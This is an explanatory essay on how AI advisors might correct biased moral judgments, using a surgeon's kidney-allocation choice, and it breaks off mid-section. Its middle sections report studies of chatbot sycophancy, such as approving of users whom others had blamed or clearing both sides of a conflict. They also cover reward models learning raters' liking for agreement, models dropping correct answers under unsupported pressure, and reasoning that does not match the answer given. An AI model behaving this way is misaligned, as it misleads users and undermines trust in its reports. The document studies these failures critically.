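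The surgeon's choice at 3 a.m. doesn't meet the standard because she hasn't read the charts or heard from the patients. Answers in the kidney surveys don't meet it because the patients are fictional, and answers about the pair that split the public 53% to 47% would also fail the test of agreement. Much of the data researchers have collected about kidney choices would therefore not qualify.

These conditions give judges facts and an understanding of other people's lives, and remove their personal stake. They protect against haste, fear and favouritism, but not against a shared bias. If all competent judges prefer talkative patients, that preference will pass the test of agreement.

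Rawls offers a partial remedy. He looks for principles that would produce the judges' verdict in each case if someone applied them deliberately. He then asks whether competent judges accept the principles after open discussion, and whether the principles help to resolve disputed cases. A principle that does well on these tests can count against some of the original verdicts. Suppose the verdicts fit the rule "longest wait first" except when a patient is homeless. When the judges notice the exception, they may keep the rule and decide that the verdicts that break it were wrong. Ideally they could trace the error to a false belief or a narrow bias. An average of their verdicts would not have revealed the error. But the remedy depends on how the judges react, and judges who thought homeless patients should wait longer would change the rule instead.

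### The veil of ignorance

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)* describes the 1951 paper as an early attempt at the central question of Rawls's mature theory. In that theory, set out in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), people choose principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They know general facts about human psychology and economics, but not their own social position, abilities or values. The idea of such a standpoint predates Rawls. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Hume thought people make moral judgments by setting aside their own interests in imagination, and later philosophers used similar standpoints to justify principles.

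Firth makes a judge impartial by adding information, whereas the veil of ignorance does so by removing it. If the surgeon had to choose a rule for allocating kidneys without knowing which patient she would be, she would have no selfish reason to favour the rich, since she might be poor. She would also have no reason to favour talkative patients because she likes them, since she wouldn't know that she did. The veil hides values too, so even the consistent racist would have to choose without his beliefs about who deserves priority, though he could reply that he sees no reason to set them aside.

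The veil doesn't determine how much risk to take. Suppose the surgeon has an equal chance of being A or B. If B gets the kidney, she can expect (5 + 20) ÷ 2 = 12.5 years of life. If A gets it, she can expect (13 + 6) ÷ 2 = 9.5. The economist John Harsanyi argued that an impartial chooser should maximise the average, which here favours B. Rawls preferred a cautious rule, *maximin*, which makes the worst outcome as good as possible. The worse-off patient can expect five years if B gets the kidney and six if A does, so maximin favours A. Rawls said he didn't intend maximin for small-scale decisions such as how a doctor treats patients, but an advisor that used the veil here would still need a rule for handling risk.

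Someone behind the veil can also hold false beliefs about the world. If everyone thought that quiet patients usually lose a transplanted kidney, that person might put talkative patients first for impartial reasons.

### Making an act wrong or showing that it is wrong

Suppose an ideal observer would disapprove of giving the kidney to A. On one view, that disapproval makes the choice wrong. On another, the choice is wrong for independent reasons, and the disapproval is evidence of this because an ideal observer would notice those reasons. *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* (Kawall 2006) defends theories that take the first view. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg need only the second view.

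The two views imply different ways for an advisor to go wrong. Since an advisor can only predict the observer's reaction,

measured gap = actual error − (prediction − observer's score) − (observer's score − correct score)

On the first view, the last term is zero by definition, so only the prediction can be wrong. On the second view, even a perfect prediction could mislead the surgeon, because a judge who knows everything and favours nobody might still lack moral insight.

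Taliaferro (2005), in *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics*, reports a related objection to the first view, that it makes sense to say an ideal observer has got something wrong. One reply is that the observer is God, and that God's approving of something wrong, like water without H₂O, may seem conceivable but isn't possible. An advisor doesn't need to settle this, because evidence is enough for a warning. Taliaferro also gives an argument that helps explain why the surgeon should take such evidence seriously. It would be peculiar for her to condemn a choice while believing that she would approve of it if she were impartial, knew the facts and understood how everyone involved felt.

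### Objections and replies

Two observers could have all six of Firth's traits and still disagree about the kidney. One might care more about B's six extra years of life, and the other about A's nine years on the list. Taliaferro has argued that there is no reason to expect ideal observers to disagree, but Thomas Carson allows that they may. Ben-Moshe's *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* quotes Carson's conclusion that if ideal observers agree on only some moral questions, then only those questions have an objectively correct answer. Carson's view is more useful for an advisor, because observers who disagreed about A and B could still agree that the surgeon shouldn't favour a friend. The advisor could then report favouritism without taking a side on how much the extra years of life matter.

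Critics also say the theory is circular, because calling an observer ideal for being impartial already takes a moral position. Someone who thinks a surgeon owes extra loyalty to patients she has treated for years would describe the ideal observer differently. Taliaferro points out that if philosophers disagree about whether impartiality is desirable, it isn't an obvious moral ideal. If so, requiring it is a substantive claim, but the theory's defenders still have to explain why it is the right trait to require.

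Ben-Moshe accepts that his theory starts from a commitment to impartiality, but argues that almost everyone already has that commitment. Even slaveholders thought that someone judging a dispute between two of them should be impartial, but they went wrong by leaving enslaved people out. Ben-Moshe builds on Adam Smith's *impartial spectator*, an imagined third person who is well informed and sympathetic but has no connection to anyone involved. He thinks people first imagine a spectator who applies their own society's standards fairly. With more information and more sympathy for those left out, they can then imagine one who takes everyone affected into account and can therefore judge a whole society to be wrong.

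Ben-Moshe's example is John Newton, an English slave-ship captain who became an abolitionist. Newton had lived among Africans, and he drew on that experience to contradict people who claimed that African women lacked finer feelings. The case shows how someone's impartiality might widen, but not that a slaveholder who knew all the facts would have to follow Newton. Ben-Moshe also says that his psychological explanation may not hold for everyone. An advisor's designers would therefore have to decide for themselves that all patients count equally, a moral choice that few surgeons would dispute.

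A more practical objection is that nobody can observe such a judge. Firth himself wrote that "any plausible description of an ideal observer will be a partial description of God". Linda Zagzebski and Geoffrey Sayre-McCord doubt that human beings can anticipate how an ideal observer would react. Kawall replies that we can predict a bat's behaviour without echolocating, and that our predictions need only be reliable, not certain. He adds that the theory is an account of what makes acts right, not a method of deliberation. People can use any method that works, including talking to others who notice biases that they miss in themselves and learning from people of exceptional character, such as Dorothy Day, who co-founded the Catholic Worker movement and knew the lives of the poor well.

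But researchers can check their predictions about a bat by watching it, which they can't do with an ideal observer. This need not be a problem for Kawall, who thinks a person can know how the observer would react without knowing that she knows. A surgeon whom the software flags as biased can reasonably ask for more, such as evidence that its predictions are reliable. Choosing people of exceptional character also brings back the credentials problem.

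An AI model of an ideal observer can learn only from human judgments and writing. Researchers can choose better data, such as the judgments of rested and informed people, and extrapolate from how judgments change as conditions improve. If people give talkative patients ten extra points when they have no information, eight when they have some and seven when they have a lot, the model might predict that an ideal observer would give them six. But researchers can't tell from the data whether talkative patients deserve those six points or whether the points reflect a bias that no amount of information removes.

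### Weighting theories by credence

An advisor can use several theories instead of choosing one, weighting each by the surgeon's *credence* in it, meaning how likely she thinks it is to be correct. The advisor multiplies each theory's score for a patient by her credence in that theory, adds up the results, and recommends the patient with the highest total. Suppose her credences are 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20.

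| Principle | Credence | Difference between the patients | Credence × difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most years of life gained | 0.55 | B by 6 years | B by 3.30 |
| Longest wait | 0.25 | A by 7 years | A by 1.75 |
| Greatest urgency | 0.20 | A by 10 percentage points | A by 2.00 |

Patient A scores higher by 0.45. But if the advisor writes the difference in urgency as 0.10 instead of 10 percentage points, the last line becomes 0.02 and B scores higher by 1.53, even though the patients and the surgeon's credences are the same. The theories have no common scale, so someone has to decide how many years of life on one theory matter as much as a ten-point difference in risk on another.

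One proposal is to divide each theory's scores by their standard deviation. Suppose that, across the waiting list, the standard deviations are 6 years of life gained, 2.5 years of waiting and 8 percentage points of risk. B then leads by 0.55 on life gained, and A leads by 0.70 on waiting and 0.25 on risk, so A wins by 0.95 to 0.55. If waits on the list varied more, with a standard deviation of 7 years, A's combined lead on waiting and risk would shrink to 0.50 and B would win. It seems odd that the choice between A and B depends on how long other patients have waited.

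The advisor could avoid scales by giving each theory votes in proportion to its credence. B would then win 55 to 45. But B would win by the same margin if B stood to gain only one more week of life than A, because votes don't reflect how much is at stake on each theory.

The credences can be biased too. A surgeon who likes patient A may become more confident in whichever theory favours A. An advisor could reduce this risk by recording her credences before a case arises, though they might still reflect a long-standing bias.

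### Collective reflective equilibrium

Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) propose *collective reflective equilibrium*, a method that adjusts the public's intuitions and ethical principles to each other. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues describe an AI version that might use machine learning to extract people's values from psychological or behavioural research. Researchers would treat these values as settled intuitions and look for ethical concepts, principles and theories that fit them. When an intuition conflicts with a principle, the intuition can also be a reason to revise the principle. Besides checking for framing effects, researchers may first need to find out which features of a case people are responding to.

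Suppose 60% of the public would make a former heavy drinker wait longer for a kidney, but only 35% would do so when the survey describes the same drinking as alcohol dependence. Researchers shouldn't treat the intuition that former drinkers should wait longer as settled until they know why the wording matters. Perhaps people think that someone with alcohol dependence had less control over their drinking. Suppose also that most people would give parents of young children some priority, whatever the survey's wording. This conflicts with the principle that only benefits to the patient should count. The researchers could revise the principle to include benefits to dependents, or they could keep it and reject the intuition, perhaps because it conflicts with a firmer conviction that childless patients matter just as much.

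Unlike an average, this method can reject a popular view. Rawls's 1951 procedure also let principles overrule some of the judges' verdicts, but it started from a select group's intuitions instead of the public's. This method has no formula for choosing between an intuition and a principle when they conflict, so two teams with the same data could reach different results. A prejudice could also survive if it didn't depend on wording and didn't conflict with any principle that the researchers considered.

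### Partial standards

Some standards can show that a judgment is mistaken without ranking every patient. Rawls's *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* includes several. For example, the same principles must apply to every claim in a conflict, and only relevant characteristics can make a claim stronger. If people have competing claims to food, their need for it is relevant, but the number of letters in their surnames isn't.

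An advisor can also look for choices that go against every principle under consideration. Suppose patient C would gain seven years of life, has an 8% chance of dying within a year without the kidney, and has waited six years. A has a stronger claim than C under all three principles, so A ranks above C whatever positive credences and units the advisor uses. If the surgeon chooses C over A, the advisor can question her choice without first deciding between A and B. She may still have a good reason if something else about C matters, such as C's dependents.

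Consistency is an even weaker standard, but applying it doesn't require a view about which features matter. If the surgeon prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no ranking of the three patients fits all her choices. Unless the patients' claims are equal, at least one of those choices is wrong. The inconsistency doesn't show which choice is wrong, or whether the cause is bias or noise.

A list of excluded features can reveal a bias even when no single choice is wrong. In the swap test, the patients in each pair differed only in postal code. If postal code is irrelevant, they had equal claims and the surgeon could permissibly have chosen either. Her mistake was to let postal code influence how she broke the ties. When equal claims can't all be met, Rawls suggests using an "impartially arbitrary" method, such as drawing the highest card. An advisor could use a random number at 3 a.m.

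These partial standards can detect many of the biases people worry about most, including favouritism and prejudice based on race or wealth, if the surgeon accepts the list of excluded features and the advisor has enough of her choices to test. They can't detect the bias of a surgeon who consistently gives a relevant feature somewhat too much weight.

Agreement on a range of weights would help the advisor detect the larger errors. Suppose patients, clinicians and ethicists disagree about how much a year of waiting should count, but their answers all fall between 0.2 and 1 year of life gained. If the surgeon's choices imply that she counts it as three years, the advisor has reason to question her weighting, although all these groups could share a bias against long waits. If A and B differed only in waiting time and years gained, choosing A would imply that a year of waiting is worth at least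 6 ÷ 7, or about 0.86, of a year of life. That is within the range, so the advisor would have no grounds for calling her choice of A biased.

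## What standard current AI systems apply, and how well they correct people

The surgeon can already describe patients A and B to a general-purpose chatbot and ask which should get the kidney. The chatbot's standard comes from the text it learned from, the preferences of people who rated its answers, and rules its developer wrote. Nobody designed it to judge by the surgeon's values, the public's, an expert's or a principle.

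### Text, ratings and rules

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. To predict comments on an article about drinkers and transplants, the model has to learn what people tend to say about the subject. The text is in effect a survey with no sampling plan, so people who write more have more influence on the model, and the views of patients on dialysis count only to the extent that someone has written them down.

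The developers then turn the model into a chatbot by *fine-tuning* it, or training it further on a smaller set of examples and ratings. In one common method, raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The developers use these choices to fit a *reward model*, which gives every answer a score. It usually has the same Bradley–Terry form that researchers used for kidney patients, with answers in place of patients. Further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The earlier result about constant biases applies here too. If raters reliably prefer answers that take their side, the reward model gives those answers higher scores, and collecting more ratings from the same people won't fix this.

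OpenAI and Anthropic also publish rules for their models, which OpenAI calls the Model Spec and Anthropic calls a constitution. Broadly, both tell the models to give a balanced account of contested questions. To follow such a rule, a model needs a standard for sorting moral questions into contested and settled ones. Going by the kidney surveys, whether race should count is settled, while whether dependents should count is contested. If a model treats past drinking as contested, it will give the surgeon both sides, but if it treats the matter as settled, it may tell her she is biased.

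### Siding with the user

Raters' preferences matter because people often like advice that agrees with them. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user too much. For *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, approved of what users had done or planned to do. They ran the tests between March and August 2025.

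The researchers used three sets of prompts. The first was 3,027 general requests for advice. Human replies, from Reddit users and professional columnists, approved of the person's action 39% of the time, and the models approved considerably more often. The second set was 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and the models approved 47% of the time on average. The rates for these two sets exclude replies that took no explicit stance. The third set was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, the same kind of source as *Scruples*. The researchers chose only posts whose writers the forum had blamed, and the models cleared the writer in 51% of cases on average.

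Press reports misstated the last figure. Futurism wrote that chatbots were "51 percent more likely" to support the user on these posts. HealthDay (2026) applied the paper's overall figure, 49% more often than humans, to the Reddit posts and the advice questions together. In the paper, 51% is the share of posts on which the models cleared someone whom Reddit had blamed. The human figure is 0% only because the researchers left out every post whose author Reddit had cleared, so "51 percent more" has no meaning.

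Choosing posts this way limits what the 51% can show. A model that flipped a coin would clear 50% of these posters without favouring anyone, and a model that blamed everybody would score perfectly. Measuring whether a model favours the user also requires testing it on people whom Reddit cleared. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a benchmark by Cheng et al., includes both kinds of post. GPT-4o agreed with Reddit most often overall, but it frequently cleared people whom Reddit had blamed. Google's Gemini often made the opposite mistake, so someone who asked it whether they had behaved badly might have been more at risk of undeserved blame than of flattery.

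The study also compares single models with a group's verdict, and individual Reddit users would disagree with some of those verdicts too. If individual users judged the poster not at fault in 20% of the posts (an invented figure), it would be fair to compare the models' 51% with that 20%. Cheng and colleagues report that their conclusion holds with other baselines, including the judgments of online crowdworkers.

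### What a Reddit verdict is worth

The label on each post is less of a consensus than the word suggests. According to the 2025 preprint of the paper, the researchers took the verdict from the top comment. Users vote comments up or down, so the top comment has some support, but early or witty comments may attract votes for reasons other than their verdict. Readers can also see one another's comments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgments.

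However, the readers whose verdicts Cheng and colleagues used heard only one side, from a person with every reason to tell the story favourably. If readers still blamed that person, the case is probably fairly clear. A verdict in that person's favour is weaker evidence, because the other person never got to reply.

Nothing protects the verdicts from biases that the forum's members share. Cheng and colleagues say that the baseline may reflect the norms of a particular population, and that their human experiments probably reflect dominant American norms. Suppose someone refuses to lend money to a brother. If most members think adults owe their siblings little, they will say the refusal was acceptable, and a chatbot trained to match them will say the same to users from families with stronger obligations. The chatbot would score well on the Reddit test even if its advice to those users was wrong.

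For everyday rudeness, Reddit users' judgments are a reasonable check on whether a chatbot is too lenient. In one example, someone left rubbish hanging in a park that had no bins, and GPT-4o called their intention to clean up "commendable". Almost anyone can see that this is too generous without a theory of morality. But agreeing with Reddit about littering is little evidence that a model would give the right weight to a nine-year wait for a kidney.

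### Asking about both sides of a conflict

Researchers can test for sycophancy while relying less on Reddit by describing the same conflict from each person's side and checking whether the model tells both people they weren't in the wrong. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, ran this test on 1,000 pairs of stories with ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In one pair, the first version is told by a 15-year-old who is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and in the second the mother asks whether she was wrong to take a much-needed night out.

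Coin flips would clear both sides in 25% of pairs. DeepSeek did so in 82.3% of pairs through its programming interface and in 43% on its consumer website. But across the four models and several measures of sycophancy, including softened criticism, answers on the consumer sites were generally more sycophantic. Most studies of sycophancy use the programming interface, while companies often add their own instructions and filters on consumer sites, so the written rules that apply to a user's conversation may differ from the ones researchers test.

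This test still depends on the moral premise that at least one party is at fault. Two people can quarrel without either having done wrong, and Klem and Peters allowed the models only two answers, at fault or not. They partly address this by starting from posts whose writers Reddit had cleared and treating the other party as the one at fault. Even so, a model that clears both sides in 82% of opposing pairs barely distinguishes between them. If the surgeon and a patient she had passed over each asked such a model about her decision, it would probably tell both that they were right.

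### Being right and making amends

Cheng and colleagues then tested how such answers affect people, in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 US participants. In two of them, participants imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts. Reddit users had blamed the writer of each post, but GPT-4o had not. Participants read a reply that either approved of the writer's conduct or criticised it, then rated how right they were and how willing they were to apologise, put things right or change their own behaviour. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds.

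| Experiment | Participants | Effect on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects are differences on seven-point scales between people who got the approving reply and people who got the critical one. Neither the tone nor the label significantly changed these effects. In participants' messages to the other person, 50% apologised or admitted fault after an approving reply, compared with 75% after a critical one.

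In the imagined conflicts, Reddit's verdict gives some reason to think the approving reply misled people. The live chats have no such standard. The researchers deliberately asked about conflicts in which reasonable people could support either side, and nobody heard the other person's account. They instructed one chatbot to treat the participant's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified, whatever the participant said. Some participants who became less willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for, and the critical chatbot may have made others feel undeserved guilt.

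The experiments also had no group that got neutral advice or no advice, so they can't show how much of each gap came from flattery and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues say they left out a neutral reply because people often read neutral replies as approval. A group that thought about the conflict without advice for as long as the chat lasted would have avoided that problem.

Participants rated the approving replies about 9–15% higher in quality. They didn't seem to notice the flattery, since 7% volunteered that the approving chatbot was objective or unbiased and 8% said this of the critical one. Many developers use ratings like these to fine-tune their models. If the surgeon rates an answer highly because it agrees that she should choose A, training on her rating will make the next version a little more likely to agree with the next surgeon.

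### A preference for doing nothing

Models have moral biases besides a bias towards the user. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) asked a range of models what people should do in realistic dilemmas, and compared their answers on 22 dilemmas with those of a representative US sample of 285 people. In dilemmas that set costs and benefits against moral rules, the models had a stronger tendency than the people to favour not acting over acting, known as *omission bias*.

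A follow-up study by Cheung and colleagues found another bias, which people didn't show. Every model except GPT-4o leaned towards answering "no", so its advice could depend on how someone phrased the question, even when the physical action was the same. If the surgeon asks, "Should I give the kidney to A?" and later, "Should I withhold the kidney from A?", a model that answers "no" to both has given her opposite advice about the same patient.

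Cheung and colleagues also compared models with and without fine-tuning, and concluded that these biases probably come from the fine-tuning that turns a model into a chatbot. If so, the likely source is the raters and developers rather than the human-written text the models learned from. Raters may prefer cautious answers, and caution often means telling someone not to do something.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, retested omission bias on other models with 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a friend is ready to put down a badly injured deer. In the first version, the friend waits for an instruction, and the model is asked whether to have the friend go ahead. In the second, the friend will go ahead unless someone objects, and the model is asked whether to stop the friend. The consistent answers are yes and then no if the priority is to end the deer's suffering, or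 no and then yes if killing it is wrong. Lee and colleagues count two noes as omission bias and two yeses as a bias towards action.

| Model | No to both | Yes to both | Same outcome in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27% | 8% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 17% | 1% | 82% |
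| Llama-3.1-70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

In each model family with two sizes, the larger model showed less omission bias. Gemini had the lowest rate, but it was less consistent than two of the others because it often said yes to both. Lee and colleagues found that prompting models to consider moral principles before answering reduced omission bias and made their answers more consistent, though lower omission bias sometimes came with more bias towards action. None of the eight models is a leading model of late 2026, so the rates may be quite different in the chatbots people use now.

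The rates also depend on how the scenarios were chosen, so the table describes hard cases rather than moral questions in general. The researchers had a model answer 657 pairs in the roles of five kinds of moral philosopher, and kept the pairs on which at least two of these roles consistently favoured opposite outcomes. Omission bias averaged about 30% on the pairs they kept and about 12% on a random sample of the pairs they dropped.

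A more serious problem is that "no" means doing nothing in both versions of every scenario. A model with the other bias that Cheung and colleagues found, a tendency to answer "no", would get the same score as a model biased toward inaction. A third question, such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?", could separate the two, because only the model biased toward inaction would answer "yes".

### Whether an omission bias is a mistake

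Suppose the hospital's software will send the kidney to A unless the surgeon redirects it, and a chatbot advises her not to intervene. If the default had been B, the chatbot would have given her the same advice. The patients' claims don't change between the two cases, so the advice seems to depend on the default rather than on those claims.

But some people believe that causing harm is worse than allowing it. They might refuse to order the deer's death, also refuse to stop a friend who had decided on it, and give reasons for both answers. They are biased by Lee and colleagues' definition, but whether they are mistaken depends on whether the difference between acting and not acting matters morally, which philosophers dispute. Changing an answer because of the word "withhold" is much harder to defend. Almost everyone would put question wording on their list of excluded features, but people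 disagree about whether the difference between acting and not acting belongs there.

*LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* contains a general version of this argument. Correcting a cognitive bias in a model means choosing what should replace it, and some biases are useful shortcuts in most circumstances. A preference for inaction could be one of them, since a surgeon who is tired and hasn't read the charts may do better on average by leaving a committee's allocation in place.

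Models also respond to features that most people think should not count. Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials in which they gave nine models ethical dilemmas about people with different protected attributes. All nine models showed significant biases, and the direction varied with the model and the dilemma. The open-source models leaned more towards marginalised groups. If the surgeon asked several of these models about two patients of different races, race could bias their advice in different directions.

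### Following good and bad pressure alike

An advisor should also change its answer if the surgeon points out that it misread a chart, and keep its answer if she only insists. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested whether models yield more readily to pressure towards the right answer than towards the wrong one. They had nine models answer 1,000 factual and 2,000 moral questions, each with two options, and then added a note claiming, without giving reasons, that experts or most respondents favoured one of the options. Varying the prompt and the type and strength of the note produced 972,000 responses.

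The harmful rate is how often a model dropped a correct answer when the note endorsed the wrong one. The beneficial rate is how often it dropped a wrong answer when the note endorsed the correct one. The average rates with strongly worded notes follow.

| Questions | Correct before any note | Harmful rate | Beneficial rate | Average ratio, beneficial ÷ harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 69.1% | 31.8% | 40.2% | 1.58 |
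| Moral | 50.3% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 1.04 |

The ratios are averages of the nine models' individual ratios. Dividing the average rates instead gives about 1.26 for factual questions and 0.99 for moral ones. The two factual figures differ so much because a few models had high ratios, such as GPT-4o with 3.26. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can tell helpful pressure from misleading pressure on factual questions but not on moral ones.

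The first column of results undermines this conclusion. Each question had two options and each option was correct half the time, so 50.3% is what guessing would produce. Let pᵢ be the chance that a model abandons its answer to question i when a note endorses the other option. Then

harmful rate = average of pᵢ over the questions it got right

beneficial rate = average of pᵢ over the questions it got wrong

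In both cases the note contradicts the model's answer. The benchmark's labels determine only which questions go into which average. If the model's answers are unrelated to the labels, the labels split the questions effectively at random, so the two averages will be about equal. Their ratio will be near 1 whether the model yields to pressure always, rarely or only for good reasons. A ratio of 1.04 is therefore roughly what to expect given the 50.3%, and it adds little information about how models handle moral pressure.

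The factual result has another possible explanation under the same formulas. GPT-4o got 84.7% of the factual questions right, presumably with high confidence in many of those answers, so it would be unlikely to change them. It was probably less confident in its wrong answers and therefore changed them more easily. This alone would push the ratio above 1, even if the model could not distinguish helpful notes from unhelpful ones. Three of the nine models still had factual ratios below 1.

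Kim and Flanigan address the concern that the moral questions were ambiguous. They repeated the analysis on questions where at least seven of the nine models agreed before seeing a note, and the ratio for moral questions stayed near 1, at 0.94. Their counts imply that about two-thirds of the moral questions met this condition, compared with 18% if every model had flipped a coin. Yet the models' answers to those questions matched the benchmark's labels only 51% of the time, so their agreement did not reflect the benchmark's standard of what is right.

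The models may have leaned towards the same option letter. If most of them tended to choose option A whatever it said, they would agree with one another and still be right half the time. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral answers can change when researchers merely relabel "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". Another possibility is that the labels fit the questions badly after the researchers put the questions into a two-option format. Oddly, the smallest Llama model scored highest on the moral questions (53.4%), while GPT-4o got 48.6%.

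Some of the results don't depend on the labels. A note claiming, without argument, that others disagreed made models drop their moral answers more than a third of the time. Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning first raised the rate to about half. An instruction not to conform to outside opinion reduced it to about 17%. Rates ranged from about 11% for Llama-3.1-70B to 65% for GPT-4o-mini. All nine models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may resist more.

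An advisor is sometimes right to defer to a reported consensus, since independent agreement can be evidence. If the surgeon says that nine colleagues favour A, the advisor should ask whether they judged separately and what they had read. A model can't check a note that cites unnamed experts, so a good advisor would say that the claim could matter and explain when it would.

### Scoring reasons instead of verdicts

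Because moral verdicts are hard to check, some researchers score how a model reaches them. In the moral sensitivity test described at the beginning, the designers set the standard by deciding which changes to a situation shouldn't matter. *ELEPHANT* and Klem and Peters's adaptation of it score, among other things, whether a reply accepts the user's description of a situation without questioning it. In that part of their study, Reddit's verdicts determine which posts go into the test, the researchers write the scoring instructions, and GPT-4o applies them. Two people scored a sample of the replies as a check.

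Cheng and colleagues counted how often the chatbots in the live experiment mentioned why the other person might see things differently, a feature nearly everyone would call relevant. The approving chatbot did so in fewer than 10% of its replies, and the critical one did so much more often. This standard is modest, because a reply can consider the other person's view and still conclude that the user was right, so it is more widely acceptable than Reddit's verdicts. A hospital could similarly count how often a chatbot that has been told only about patient A asks who else is waiting.

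Someone could also grade the surgeon's advisor against a checklist. An answer about A and B might earn points for mentioning A's nine-year wait, B's six extra years of life and the uncertainty in both forecasts, and lose points for relying on either patient's postal code. People who disagree about which patient should get the kidney could agree on most of this list. But they would disagree about dependents and past drinking, so whoever wrote the list would still take sides on those features. An answer could also mention everything on the list and give one item far too much weight.

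Grading a model's reasons also assumes that those reasons are connected to its answer. Kim and Flanigan examined 500 explanations in which a model had followed a misleading note. On factual questions, the model reached the correct conclusion in about 35% of the explanations and then gave the other answer. On moral questions this happened in only 16%, and in about 82% the reasoning included the note's claim. The moral percentages are doubtful because GPT-4o-mini sorted the explanations and the moral ones were compared with labels that the models matched no more often than chance. The factual result still shows that a model can give a correct explanation and a wrong answer.

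### Testing whether people become less biased

None of these experiments tests whether an AI makes a person's moral judgment less biased. Most test models alone. Cheng and colleagues tested people but measured how right they felt, and someone can become less sure without becoming less biased. For example, a chatbot that criticises everyone will mislead users who weren't at fault as well as correct those who were.

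A direct test could reuse the earlier swap test on postal codes. Researchers would randomly assign surgeons to get advice from a chatbot, get advice on something unrelated, or spend the same time thinking, and then count how often each group chose the patient from the richer area. If the rate was 62% without advice and 55% with it, each group would need about 400 independent choices for the expected difference to reach two standard errors, and more if each surgeon made many of the choices. Researchers should also check that the rate doesn't fall well below 50%, which would mean the chatbot had replaced a bias towards the rich with one against them.

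The surgeons should make the later choices without the chatbot. Otherwise researchers couldn't tell whether a surgeon had become less biased or was just copying a less biased chatbot. Repeating the test some weeks later would help, as would including a feature the chatbot never mentioned, such as how talkative each patient is. If the surgeons improved only on postal codes, they would have learned about one bias but would still favor talkative patients as much as before.

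## When an advisor should correct someone, and what it should show

Nobody has settled which standard an advisor should use, but the surgeon can't wait for an answer because the kidney is deteriorating. If the advisor stays silent, her choice of patient A stands, whether it is right or wrong. The advisor needs a rule for when to object, and the rule must allow for the advisor's own mistakes.

### Weighing a right correction against a wrong one

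Suppose the advisor disagrees with the surgeon, and let p be the probability that it is right. It should intervene if

p × benefit of a right correction > (1 − p) × harm of a wrong correction

This is the same as p > harm ÷ (benefit + harm). Suppose, with invented numbers, that telling her to choose B does 6 units of good if A was a mistake and 9 units of harm if A was correct. The harm is larger because she may also lose confidence in her own good judgment. The threshold is then 9 ÷ 15, or 0.6.

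The threshold falls if the advisor only asks her to look again. She might miss her mistake on a second look, so the benefit drops to 3. But if A was correct, she will probably confirm it and lose two minutes, so the harm drops to 1 and the threshold to 0.25.

The value of p depends on how often she makes mistakes as well as how good the advisor is. Suppose it objects to 60% of her mistaken choices and 10% of her correct ones. If she is wrong 10% of the time at noon, in 100 choices the advisor objects to 6 mistakes and 9 correct choices, so p is 6 ÷ 15, or 0.4. If she is wrong 40% of the time at 3 a.m., it objects to 24 mistakes and 6 correct choices, so p is 0.8.

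| Time | p | Expected value of telling her to choose B | Expected value of asking her to look again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noon | 0.4 | 2.4 − 5.4 = −3.0 | 1.2 − 0.6 = +0.6 |
| 3 a.m. | 0.8 | 4.8 − 1.8 = +3.0 | 2.4 − 0.2 = +2.2 |

The advisor should only ask at noon, but telling her is somewhat better at 3 a.m. When p is between 0.6 and about 0.73, telling her passes the test but asking is still better, so the advisor should compare its options instead of taking the first that passes.

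The rule doesn't avoid the moral dispute. Nobody can observe her error rate, which is the share of her choices that differ from the correct ones, and someone who thinks the kidney should go to whoever has waited longest would see no benefit in moving it to B. The rule does explain why an advisor can correct some mistakes more confidently than others. Misreading a chart or favouring a rich patient would count as mistakes under most of the rival standards, so p can be high. The standards differ on whether she should give weight to A's children, so p will probably stay near a half in that case.

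### Verdicts, flags and questions

The advisor could give a verdict, such as "Choose B". It could flag a possible bias and give the reason: "You tend to favour patients from richer areas, and A lives in one." Or it could ask a question: "Would you still choose A if both patients lived on the same street?"

To give a verdict, the advisor needs a standard that ranks the two patients. A flag needs only a partial standard, such as a list of excluded features, and some evidence about her past choices. She can also check a flag, and might answer that she chose A because of the shorter journey to the hospital. A question needs the least support, since the advisor doesn't have to establish that postal code influenced her. But a vague question such as "Are you sure?" gives her nothing to look for, and could make her doubt a correct choice as easily as a mistaken one.

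The numbers above apply only if she thinks again when asked and usually keeps a correct choice. If she takes every question as a hint to switch, asking her does as much harm as giving a verdict. So what the advisor should show depends partly on how people react to advice, which several experiments have measured.

### How strongly advice moves people

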